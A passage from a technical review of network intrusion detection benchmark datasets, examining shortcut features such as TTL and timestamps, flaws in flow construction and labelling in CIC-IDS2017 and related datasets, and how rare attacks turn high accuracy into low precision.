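One such bias involves the time-to-live value (TTL), a counter in every packet that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The sender sets it to a starting value, commonly 64, 128 or 255, and each router on the way subtracts one, so its value on arrival depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers in between. Mahoney and Chan (2001), in *PHAD*, presented a detector that looks for unusual packet headers. It found 72 of 201 attacks in the 1999 data, with ten false alarms a day, but they later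 realised that many of these detections came from the TTL. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, report that the TTL of attack packets was one lower than that of background packets. They believe this happened because the laboratory generated the two kinds of traffic on different physical machines, even when both carried the same source address.

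To see how much accidental features of a testbed could help a detector, Mahoney and Chan built one that they said "could not possibly work". It checks one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. It records which values of that byte occur during a week without attacks, then raises an alarm at any other value. With the third byte of the source address, it found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation had found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms. With the TTL, the one-byte detector found 24 attacks with 4 false alarms.

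Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with the same number of hours of real traffic from a university department's server. The address byte no longer detected any attacks, and the TTL detected 5, with 43 false alarms. The real traffic contained 177 different TTL values and 24,924 client addresses, compared with 9 and 29 in the attack-free simulated traffic. A public web server gets new visitors all the time, so an unfamiliar address is not a sign of an attack.

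More sophisticated detectors also did worse on mixed traffic. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic at 100 false alarms, but only 30 in the mixed traffic. Mahoney and Chan checked whether the feature behind each detection had a plausible connection with the attack, using criteria that they call "somewhat subjective". Of the 57 detections that LERAD lost, 33 relied on features with no plausible connection to the attack, while the other 24 relied on plausible ones. Shortcuts therefore explain only part of the fall. Varied background traffic also makes genuine signs of an attack harder to detect without more false alarms.

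Mahoney and Chan believe that the 1998 traffic has the same faults, since the laboratory generated it the same way. But KDD Cup 99's 41 features include neither the TTL nor the addresses, so these two shortcuts can't have passed into it directly. The 1999 data remained in wide use for years. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) used a different tool and also found that the 1999 data lacked the damaged and unusual packets of real traffic.

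### The same fault in UNSW-NB15

*Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Divekar, Parekh and colleagues, 2018) recommended UNSW-NB15 as a modern substitute for KDD Cup 99. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, found that two of the dataset's features, the time-to-live (TTL) and the protocol, are enough to separate its attacks from its benign traffic with 98% accuracy. The TTL seems to reveal operating systems, and in the "Exploits" class, for example, the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from the machines that received benign traffic. The attacks also used TCP and UDP in different proportions from the benign flows.

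A feature can separate the classes without trained models relying on it. Flood tested whether models do rely on such features while re-examining AJSMA, a method by Sheatsley and colleagues for disguising attacks by changing a few of their features. Flood changed every attack flow's protocol to UDP, adjusted a related timing feature and copied the TTL values of benign traffic. Every model tested then classified every attack as benign, which shows that all these models depended on the features Flood changed. AJSMA, which uses the internals of a neural network to choose its changes, succeeded 79% of the time when Sheatsley and colleagues tried those changes on a different neural network, and 17% of the time on a decision tree. Flood's disguise is not a practical way to evade detection, because a real attacker can't turn a TCP attack into a UDP one by editing a number.

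### Six signs of a badly designed dataset

The thesis builds on *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024). Programmers call a pattern in code a "smell" when it often indicates a deeper fault, and the paper applies the idea to datasets. Flood and colleagues grouped similar flows in seven datasets, located examples from each group in the original packet captures and worked out what had happened on the testbed. They covered more than 65 attack classes and identified six "bad design smells".

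| Smell | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | A tool repeated an attack with fixed settings | All denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 requested the same web page |
| Highly dependent features | One or a few features separate the classes for reasons unrelated to the attack | TTL in UNSW-NB15 |
| Traffic collapse | The attack failed, so its flows are almost all the same | FTP password guessing against a closed port in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
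| Artificial diversity | Network faults make similar flows look different | Over 34% TCP retransmissions in Bot-IoT, against a usual maximum of about 3% |
| Unclear ground truth | Background services carry an attack label | Address lookups make up 55% of working flows in ToN-IoT's denial-of-service class |
| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what the flow did | Some stages of the infiltration attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 carry a benign label |

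All seven datasets had at least some of these problems. Flood and Engelen also reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the datasets. They looked for any analysis connecting a model's most important features with how the attack works. They judged that 28 papers had none and assumed the data contained no shortcuts.

### Testing one feature at a time

Flood also developed an automatic check for highly dependent features. For each attack class, a random forest learns to separate the attack from benign traffic using a single feature. The check repeats this for every feature and keeps the highest score:

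single-feature F1 of a class = the largest F1 that any one feature achieves alone

| Dataset | Attack class | Single-feature F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | DoS Hulk | 1.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | DDoS | 0.99 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Port scan | 0.98 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Infiltration | 0.75 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | DoS Hulk | 1.00 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | SSH password guessing | 1.00 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Infiltration | 0.63 |
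| UNSW-NB15 | Generic | 1.00 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Reconnaissance | 0.95 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Exploits | 0.88 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Fuzzers | 0.66 |

In CIC-IDS2017, nine of the twelve classes that Flood could measure score 0.95 or more. Flood also ran the check on twelve datasets from other fields, where the task is to find rare cases such as thyroid disease. Most of these datasets contain real measurements, and only one of the twelve scored 0.95 or more.

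A high score doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, since the feature might reflect something the attack has to do. Comparing two testbeds can help distinguish these cases. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window (the amount of data a machine reports it can receive at the start of a connection) identifies Hulk almost perfectly. But when Flood used the same feature to look for Hulk in CIC-IDS2017, a random forest identified no Hulk flows. The initial window usually depends on a machine's operating system and settings, so the 2018 result probably reflects how the attacking machines were configured.

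In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues applied an even simpler method to 17 datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malware. After removing duplicates and any shortcut features they knew of, they allowed one comparison per feature, such as "is the initial window larger than 8,000 bytes?", and averaged the answers of all the comparisons that did better than chance. Their main metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

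On USB-IDS-1, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks, a single comparison on the initial window reached 0.999. The averaged comparisons also reached 0.999 for DDoS attacks in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. But when D'hooge and colleagues merged several of the Canadian institute's datasets, the AUROC for DDoS was only 0.842. The lower score would be expected if the best thresholds were specific to each testbed, but merging also added new attack tools, which would make the task harder anyway. On UNSW-NB15, two of the best single features were based on the TTL. Removing these and other shortcuts lowered the AUROC by about 0.1, to 0.78.

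The simple method did no better than chance on CTU-13 and CIDDS-001. D'hooge and colleagues conclude that no method could do well on these two datasets because the attack and benign values overlap so much. Their test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because one threshold can't isolate attacks whose values lie in the middle of the benign range, but a decision tree with several thresholds sometimes can.

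These experiments show what a model could learn from a dataset, but not which features a particular model has learned to use. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool for finding those features. It takes a trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree that imitates the model closely but is small enough to read. If the tree's first split is on the TTL, the model has probably learned a shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models and found evidence of shortcut learning, reliance on chance correlations, and weakness on data unlike the training data. However, the tree only approximates the model, and someone who understands the attack still has to judge whether the splits make sense.

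### Complex models that gain nothing

A shortcut also makes detectors hard to compare, because a simple model can use it as well as a sophisticated one. LUCID, a DDoS detector by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, is a convolutional neural network that reads ten features from each of the first few packets in a flow, which makes 100 numbers when it reads ten packets. Flood replaced these with three numbers (the total TCP size, the total packet size and the duration) and trained a random forest on them.

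| Model | Inputs per flow | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 100 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Random forest | 3 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Random forest, without failed connections | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models scored this high because the attackers in CIC-IDS2017 always requested the web server's default page. The server's response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in about 97% of the attack flows and in none of the benign ones. Most of the models' remaining errors were connections that had failed to open. Flood argues that such stray flows make a trivial task look slightly difficult. A score of 100% would make researchers suspicious, but 99.7% seems to leave room for a better model.

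This result doesn't show that LUCID is a poor detector. Information about individual packets may well be useful when attackers request many different pages, but testing on CIC-IDS2017 can't show whether it is, because three numbers are already enough to detect the attacks in that dataset.

Singla and colleagues designed a method for training a neural network to detect a new type of attack from few examples, but most of its advantage over an ordinary network disappeared after Flood cleaned the data. In Flood's reproduction on UNSW-NB15 with 100 examples, the method was 88.0% accurate, compared with 82% for the ordinary network. Flood then removed TTL and timing features that revealed the class, along with flows that were nearly identical across several attack classes. The method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, while the ordinary network's stayed at 82%. With longer training, the ordinary network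 reached 84.4%.

### Timestamps and the detection of unfamiliar attacks

CADE, a method by Yang and colleagues, is meant to detect traffic that no longer resembles its training data. It learns to place flows of the same class close together and flows of different classes far apart, then flags a new flow as unfamiliar if it is far from every known class. Yang and colleagues tested it on benign traffic and three types of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained it on two of the attack types at a time and checked whether it flagged the third as unfamiliar.

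However, they kept the time of recording as a feature. Each attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place within a short period, so a flow could look unfamiliar just because of when it occurred. Flood and Engelen repeated the test with and without timestamps, on the original dataset and on a version in which Liu, Engelen and colleagues had corrected the flows and labels. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Attack left out of training | Original, with timestamps | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamps | Corrected, without |
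|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

On the original data, removing the timestamps ruined the results for two of the three attacks, so timestamps were a shortcut in the published test. On the corrected data, CADE still scored above 0.99 without them for Hulk and infiltration, contrary to Flood's statement that performance fell severely in every setup but the original one. CADE may have detected something unusual about the attacks themselves or used a different shortcut, and this experiment doesn't show which.

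### How varied the attacks are

Flood also developed a measure of how varied the flows in a class are, to allow comparisons with other fields. A neural network compresses each flow into 16 numbers. For each pair of these, Flood calculates R², the share of the variation in one number that the other can predict. If every number perfectly predicts all the others, the flows vary in only one way.

Flood's formula treats the 16 numbers as points in a network, with a weight of 1 − R² on the link between each pair, and adds up the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network (its Laplacian). That sum always equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so the measure, "spectral input complexity", reduces to a simple average:

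complexity = average of (1 − R²) over all pairs

The measure is 0 if every number perfectly predicts every other and 1 if none predicts any other. The main comparison is with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that researchers generally regard as easy.

| Data | Range of complexity over classes |
|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 to 9 | 0.229–0.586 |
| Traffic on an internet backbone between the US and Japan, by port | 0.025–0.257 |
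| CIC-IDS2017, attacks | 0.000–0.043 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attacks | 0.000–0.066 |

The comparison with MNIST is not quite fair, because many flow features are calculated from one another, such as the total, mean and maximum packet size, and this lowers the score of any flow dataset. The backbone traffic is a better comparison, and most of it is also several times as varied as the attacks. The measure describes variety within a class, not how hard it is to tell that class from others. Two very uniform classes may be impossible to separate if they look the same. Low complexity is therefore a reason to suspect that a dataset tests detectors on too narrow a range of attacks, but it doesn't identify a shortcut.

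### Why holding out campaigns doesn't help

A campaign-level holdout reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut differs between campaigns. A detector that has learned to label flows from 10:43 to 11:00 on a certain Wednesday as attacks will fail on a campaign from Thursday. But if every attack on the testbed shares the same feature, the detector learns that shortcut from the training campaigns, and the shortcut works just as well on the held-out campaign.

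In CIC-IDS2017, for example, a detector trained on Hulk may learn to flag the web page's replies of about 11,595 bytes. This rule can also catch a different tool that requests the same page, which would make it look as if the detector had generalised. Similarly, the TTL shortcut may help explain why Campos's random forest remained almost perfect on held-out groups of UNSW-NB15.

A holdout can fail to expose a shortcut, even one that differs between campaigns, if the task is to detect unfamiliar traffic. In the CADE experiment, Yang and colleagues left a whole attack type out of training, but its recording time was then unfamiliar too, so the timestamps helped CADE detect the attack instead of causing errors.

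### Is the attack easy to detect, or only the dataset?

Some high scores may be deserved, because some attacks really are easy to detect. A flood has to send many requests, and a port scan has to try many ports. If one simple rule finds them, a network may not need anything more. In Mahoney and Chan's experiment, the first byte of the source address still identified the Neptune flood after they had added real traffic. Neptune forges addresses from ranges that nobody uses, so the unusual address is part of how the attack works. Flood also stresses that a smell is only a warning and doesn't by itself invalidate a result or refute a method.

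This reply is reasonable, and neither a high single-feature F1 nor a tie between LUCID and a random forest refutes it. We would expect both results if the attack were easy to detect, but also if the detector had learned to recognise a web page.

Researchers can test a suspect feature with an ablation, in which they remove it and retrain the model, but other features may carry the same information. The size of the web page, for example, also affects the mean packet size and the number of packets, so the detector could still recognise the page and keep its high score. A fall in the score may mean that the removed feature also contained information about the attack.

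A better ablation changes the traffic and keeps the features the same. For the web page, researchers would run the same attack tool against many pages of different sizes and have the simulated users visit the same pages. Page size would then not indicate whether a flow is an attack. Three tests would be informative if the benign traffic, model and settings were held fixed.

| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | What a low score would mean |
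|---|---|---|
| One page | The same page | The detector can't find the attack even on its own testbed |
| One page | Many pages | The detector relied on the page |
| Many pages | Many pages | The features contain too little information to find the attack without the shortcut |

If a detector scores well in all three, the flood really is easy to detect, at least for the web page. If it fails only the second, it learned a shortcut even though a better rule was available, and more varied training data would probably fix this.

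Flood ran a test similar to the third one. It used a traffic generator to attack web pages of up to 12 megabytes over connections with five different speeds, in 125 combinations, and added the flows to the backbone traffic. A random forest that used only packet sizes had an F1 of 0.681, compared with 1.0 for the Hulk attack in CIC-IDS2017. The complexity of the attack traffic rose to 0.141, so a flood can be less uniform than those in the public datasets. Packet sizes evidently worked so well in CIC-IDS2017 because the attacks there were so uniform. But the benign traffic also changed between the two tests, and the forest had no information about timing or the number of connections, which might have been enough to detect the flood.

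Researchers who can't generate new traffic can edit the test flows instead, as Flood did with the TTL and protocol in UNSW-NB15. This takes much less work, but it can produce flows that could never occur on a real network. Both approaches test only for shortcuts that researchers have thought of, so a detector that passes the test with varied web pages may still identify attacks by the attackers' operating system.

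## Errors in flow construction and labels

Software produces the flow records and labels that a detector learns from. Faults in that software can create patterns in the flows that are unrelated to any attack, and can mislabel flows. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) retraced how CIC-IDS2017 was made, from the attack tools and packet captures to the finished files. They found faults at almost every stage and repaired most of them.

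### One connection, several flows

A TCP connection normally ends with four packets. One side sends a packet with the FIN flag to signal that it has no more data to send. The other side acknowledges this, sends its own FIN and receives an acknowledgement. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN, so it put the remaining packets in a new flow, which usually contained just an acknowledgement and a FIN.

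These leftovers, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", make up 25.9% of all flows in CIC-IDS2017 and about half of the flows in some attack classes. FTP password guessing, for example, shrank from 7,934 flows to 3,984 when the researchers rejoined the pieces.

CICFlowMeter also ignored RST packets, which abort a connection immediately, so later traffic with the same addresses and ports could be added to a flow that should have ended. After an appendix timed out, the next flow sometimes had its source and destination swapped. Because the labels depended on which host was the source and which was the destination, a reversed attack flow could be labeled benign.

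Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found 34 miscalculated features in the published files. The version of CICFlowMeter they examined swapped the counts of SYN and PSH flags and counted the first packet of every flow twice when calculating packet lengths. It also misread some Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) packets as IP traffic from the address 8.0.6.4.

Such errors do not necessarily lower a test score, because the training and test flows both contain them. They would matter if a detector trained on these files were given flows from a correct tool, because its "SYN count" feature would then count SYN flags, which it did not do in the training data.

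### Labels set by address and time

The institute based its labels on addresses and the attack schedule, but Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the published times before they could reproduce the labels. Rosay and colleagues asked one of the dataset's makers, who confirmed that the labels came from a proprietary program that isn't public.

This method ignores what a flow contains. Every attack in the dataset except the port scans requires the attacker to send data over an open connection. But the attacker sent data in only 151 of the 1,365 web password-guessing flows that remained after the flow repair. The infected machines in the "Bot" class tried to connect to the machine that controlled them, which rejected about two in three attempts. Many Slowloris flows are failed connections to a server that the attack had already brought down.

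Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows as "Attempted" and counted them as benign in their experiments. They argue that a detector that examines one flow at a time has no way to link a failed connection to a larger attack. This is reasonable for such a detector, but the owner of an infected machine that keeps trying to contact its controller would want an alarm, so the right label depends on what the detector is for. Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, reviewed 36 datasets and know of none that defines exactly what a label describes. For example, a flow labelled "port scan" could be the scanner's probe or the targeted machine's harmless reply that the port is closed.

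Relabelling couldn't fix the Hulk attack traffic. According to Engelen and colleagues, Hulk should make the server hold each connection open for about two minutes, but the copy used on the testbed asked the server to close it. They conclude that the attack was ineffective and that the Hulk class can't serve its purpose. Hulk accounts for 41% of attack flows in the original dataset and 37% in their corrected version. Any version built from the same packets has the same problem. Still, the tool made more than 150,000 connections in 17 minutes, so a detector that flags them has found something unusual.

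### How the scores moved

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on a random 75% of flows and tested it on the rest. They did this for the original data, after repairing the flows, and after also relabelling the failed connections. The table shows the number of flows in selected classes and the F1 scores. (Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page.)

| Class | Flows, original | Flows repaired | Labels also changed | F1, original | Flows repaired | Labels also changed |
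|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 36 | 48 | 32 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
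| All classes, weighted by size | 2,827,912 | 2,266,916 | 2,266,916 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The totals are sums over the classes, with failed connections counted as benign in the last version. The published table lists 447,362 "Attempted" flows, but the attack classes lost only 9,103 flows at that step. Benign flows fell by exactly 447,362 at the previous step, so the table's figure is probably a mistake.

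The weighted average stayed at 0.99 because rare classes barely affect it. Bot traffic makes up 0.07% of the original flows, so raising its F1 from 0.60 to 0.99 would add less than 0.0003 to the average. Macro-F1 over all 15 classes works out at about 0.81, 0.79 and 0.90 for the three versions, but it is also unreliable here because some classes have only a few test flows. For example, the forest missed all three SQL injection flows in the repaired test set, which gave that class an F1 of 0.

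The test flows and their labels changed along with the training data, and relabelling moved two-thirds of the Bot class to benign. The forest's F1 of 0.99 for Bot therefore doesn't mean that it now detects the flows it used to miss.

### Why errors push scores both ways

Appendices can raise a score because they are easy to recognise. If half of an attack class consists of appendices that a detector always catches, and it catches 60% of the real attack flows, its recall is 80%. Removing the appendices lowers recall to 60%, even though the detector is no worse at finding attacks. Something similar probably happened with Bot and infiltration, whose F1 fell when the appendices disappeared. The forest had distinguished the appendices of different classes mainly by four features, including header length and initial TCP window, that reflected quirks of the attack tools.

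Wrong labels usually lower a score. A failed connection looks much the same whether a bot or an ordinary program attempted it, so if some are labelled "Bot" and others "benign", a model can't classify them all correctly. In the original data, the forest had learned to identify bot traffic by its RST packets, a sign of failed connections.

The relabelled data may have made the task artificially easy in a different way. The new label depends on whether the attacker sent any data, and the flow features contain that information. The forest could therefore learn the relabelling rule, and the absence of RST packets did become an important sign of bot traffic. Relabelling seems more useful for Slowhttptest. The F1 score barely changed, but the forest began to use the gaps between packets, and this attack works by leaving long gaps.

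A consistent label error can also leave the score unchanged. On the Thursday of the recording, the infiltration attack included a large port scan that the institute labelled benign, and Engelen and colleagues' corrected version kept that label. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, trained and tested a random forest on that version's Thursday flows. The model had an accuracy of 99.99% and a precision of 100%, so it raised no alarm on the scan. It had learned to classify port scans as benign, which counted as correct because the test data had the same label error.

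### Further corrected versions

Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, addressed unlabelled attacks and the duplicated and misordered packets in the captures. Following the same procedure, Pekar and Jozsa removed about 2.6 million duplicates from 56.4 million packets (4.6%). Lanvin and colleagues' version of the dataset labels 64,185 of Thursday's flows as port scans, which raises that day's attack flows from 222 in Engelen and colleagues' version to 64,407. In Pekar and Jozsa's tests, the F1 for Thursday rose from 0.937 to 0.983, but most of the attacks in the second test were port scans.

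Rosay and colleagues wrote a new flow tool, LycoSTand, and used it to build LYCOS-IDS2017. LycoSTand closes a flow at the first FIN or RST and discards the leftover packets, whereas Engelen and colleagues had waited for both sides to send a FIN. Rosay and colleagues left out all of Thursday afternoon because they couldn't tell for certain which of its flows were attacks. They then trained seven kinds of classifier on random samples with equal numbers of attack and benign flows. The table gives the accuracy of four of these classifiers at separating attacks from benign traffic.

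| Classifier | CIC-IDS2017 | LYCOS-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 88.10% | 96.59% |
| Linear support vector machine | 96.98% | 99.50% |
| Neural network | 99.10% | 99.72% |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 99.96% |

All seven improved, and the weakest improved by far the most. The first two methods can only draw straight boundaries between classes, so faulty features and labels probably hurt them more than they hurt a random forest, which can isolate small groups of odd flows. The random forest already scored 99.90% on the faulty data, and removing the errors brought the scores even closer to 100%, so these errors can't be the main reason for near-perfect scores on random splits.

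*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. It reports many new errors in how the attacks ran, how CICFlowMeter computed features and how the institute assigned labels. It also reconstructs the labelling rules and publishes them for the first time. One error is that the captures for 2 March 2018 include a copied file of the previous day's traffic, which *CNS2022 Code* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) tells users to delete because it duplicates flows. Campos's detectors did so much better on held-out campaigns in Liu and colleagues' version of CIC-IDS2017.

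The faults extend beyond these two datasets. Rosay and colleagues looked for four signs of them, such as the false address 8.0.6.4, in the five datasets that the institute made with CICFlowMeter. They found all four signs in all five datasets, including CIC-DDoS2019.

### What changes with another flow tool

The corrected versions still depend on the choice of flow tool. Pekar and Jozsa found that the patched CICFlowMeter keeps updating a flow after marking it as finished, so some flows contain more than 100 FIN or RST flags. They also note that commercial tools usually end a flow at the first FIN or RST. Engelen and colleagues' repair follows the TCP standard more closely, but a detector trained on the repaired flows might receive rather different flows from a company's routers.

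Pekar and Jozsa reprocessed the packets with another tool, NFStream, and made two versions. They got 2.11 million flows when only a timeout ended a flow, and 3.15 million when a FIN or RST also did.

A random forest scored highly on all five versions they compared, and they say that their findings "do not corroborate" the large improvements that earlier teams reported. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In their tests on individual attack types, recall equals accuracy in every row, which happens when the average weights each class by its size. Such an average gives little weight to rare classes, where Engelen and colleagues had found the largest gains. When the forest had to tell Tuesday's attacks from benign traffic, its F1 did rise from 0.871 on the original data to at least 0.999 on the other versions. But a forest with 15 selected features also scored above 0.99 on the original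 Tuesday data, so the choice of features may explain the 0.871.

In *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*, Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024) found larger effects with HERA, a tool built on the flow program Argus. They reprocessed three days of CIC-IDS2017 and part of UNSW-NB15, matched features with similar meanings and trained four tree-based models to identify attack types. These are the random forest's results.

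| Dataset | Flows | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Original | 96.1% | 0.842 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | HERA | 99.8% | 0.984 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Original | 77.9% | 0.494 |
| UNSW-NB15 | HERA | 97.7% | 0.605 |

Pinto and colleagues attribute the gains to better flow construction, but the class proportions also changed. In UNSW-NB15, benign flows make up 78% of the original extract and 93% of HERA's. If the test sets had the same mix, a model that called every flow benign would gain 15 of the 20 points of accuracy. Heartbleed, one of the eight classes in CIC-IDS2017, has 11 flows in the original and 19 in HERA's version. Missing all of its test flows would lower macro-F1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as the whole improvement. The models also had only ten features, all about timing, so they had little other information to use if the tool measured time badly.

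### One name, many test sets

The different repairs have produced several datasets that are all called CIC-IDS2017. The counts in the table come from Pekar and Jozsa, except those for LYCOS-IDS2017, which come from Rosay and colleagues.

| Version | All flows | Web password guessing | DoS Slowhttptest | Thursday's port scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,830,743 | 1,507 | 5,499 | Labelled benign |
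| Engelen and colleagues | 2,091,670 | 151 | 1,742 | Labelled benign |
| Lanvin and colleagues | 2,096,448 | 151 | 1,742 | 64,185 attack flows |
| LYCOS-IDS2017 | 1,837,500 | 1,360 | 4,866 | Left out |
| NFStream, timeouts only | 2,111,131 | 151 | 2,727 | 63,957 attack flows |
| NFStream, FIN or RST | 3,153,360 | 151 | 2,732 | 71,262 attack flows |

At 90% recall for web password guessing, a detector finds about 136 flows in one version of the dataset and 1,224 in another, most of which are probably failed connections. Comparing results from two papers that use different versions therefore can't show which detector is better, even if both papers use the same measure and the same kind of split.

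Results were hard to compare even before the corrections, because researchers also select and merge classes as they like. In *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis*, Holland, Mittal and colleagues (2022) compared five papers that used CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two had the same class counts. Benign flows ranged from 80,000 to 454,396. One paper reported 6 infiltration flows and another reported 66,914, probably because the second team counted Thursday's port scan as infiltration. Holland and colleagues propose storing labels inside the packet captures, so that researchers who build flows with different tools start from the same labels.

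The uncorrected files are still in use. Rosay and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the "vast majority" of publications relied on the institute's own files, but they gave no count, and there doesn't seem to be a more recent count. Two papers from June 2026, *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* and *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity*, describe a dataset of 2.8 million flows with 78 features, which matches the original. Zaro and Campos both used corrected flows in their November 2026 work. However, Campos left out the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 because its roughly 63 million flows, about four times the original number, needed too much computing power and storage.

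Other papers use extracts that match none of these versions. *Extending XReason* (2025) tests on 8,853 flows from a customised extract, while *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) draws its test data from 1,027,644 individual packets. A score "on CIC-IDS2017" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the version, the flow tool and its settings, the number of flows in each class, and how it handled the failed connections.

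## Rare attacks and false alarms

A dataset can have correct flows and labels and still contain an unrealistic share of attacks. Whoever builds a testbed decides how long each attack runs, so attacks can make up a fifth of one dataset and nearly all of another. On a working network, attacks are usually a tiny share of the traffic, so a detector with the same error rates produces mostly false alarms.

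### How 99% accuracy becomes 1% precision

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N flows, πN are attacks, and the detector catches RπN of them. The other (1 − π)N flows are benign, and F(1 − π)N of them raise an alarm. Precision is the share of all these alarms that are real:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision, which is the probability of an attack given an alarm. Suppose a network carries one million flows, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector has a recall of 0.99.

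| | False-positive rate 0.01 | False-positive rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Missed attacks | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 1.0% | 9.0% |

Even with the lower false-positive rate, there are ten false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate F has to be about as small as Rπ, which is one in 10,000 here. Better recall hardly changes the proportion of alarms that are real, since catching the last missed attack would add one true alarm to about 10,000 others. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of either detector.

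### The same detector at different attack shares

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, report that 80.32% of flows in CIC-IDS2017 are benign, so about a fifth are attacks. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) reports that about 97% of flows in CIC-DDoS2019 are attacks after duplicates are removed and each class is capped at 200,000 flows. Nearly every flow in the Bot-IoT extract is an attack. The table shows results for the two detectors above at these attack shares and at three lower ones. It also includes two "detectors" that ignore the traffic.

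| Traffic | Attack share | Precision, F = 0.01 | Precision, F = 0.001 | Accuracy of "always benign" | Accuracy of "always attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT extract | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| CIC-DDoS2019, processed | 97% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 3% | 97% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 19.7% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Hypothetical network | 1% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99% | 1% |
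| Hypothetical network | 0.1% | 9.0% | 49.8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The example above | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |

The detector with F = 0.01 is 99% accurate in every row because it misclassifies 1% of attacks and 1% of benign flows. Its precision is nearly perfect on the two attack-heavy datasets only because they contain so little benign traffic that could trigger false alarms.

F1 has the same weakness, as the Bot-IoT extract showed earlier. When 97% of flows are attacks, a detector that labels every flow an attack gets 0.955 even if we weight each class's F1 by its size, which is why *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* calls weighted F1 a "majority-class trap". A detector can also have a low false-positive rate and still miss attacks. In one of that paper's tests on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest raised alarms on only 0.11% of benign flows, but its macro-F1 was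 about 0.02 because it missed the attack types absent from its training data.

### Axelsson's argument

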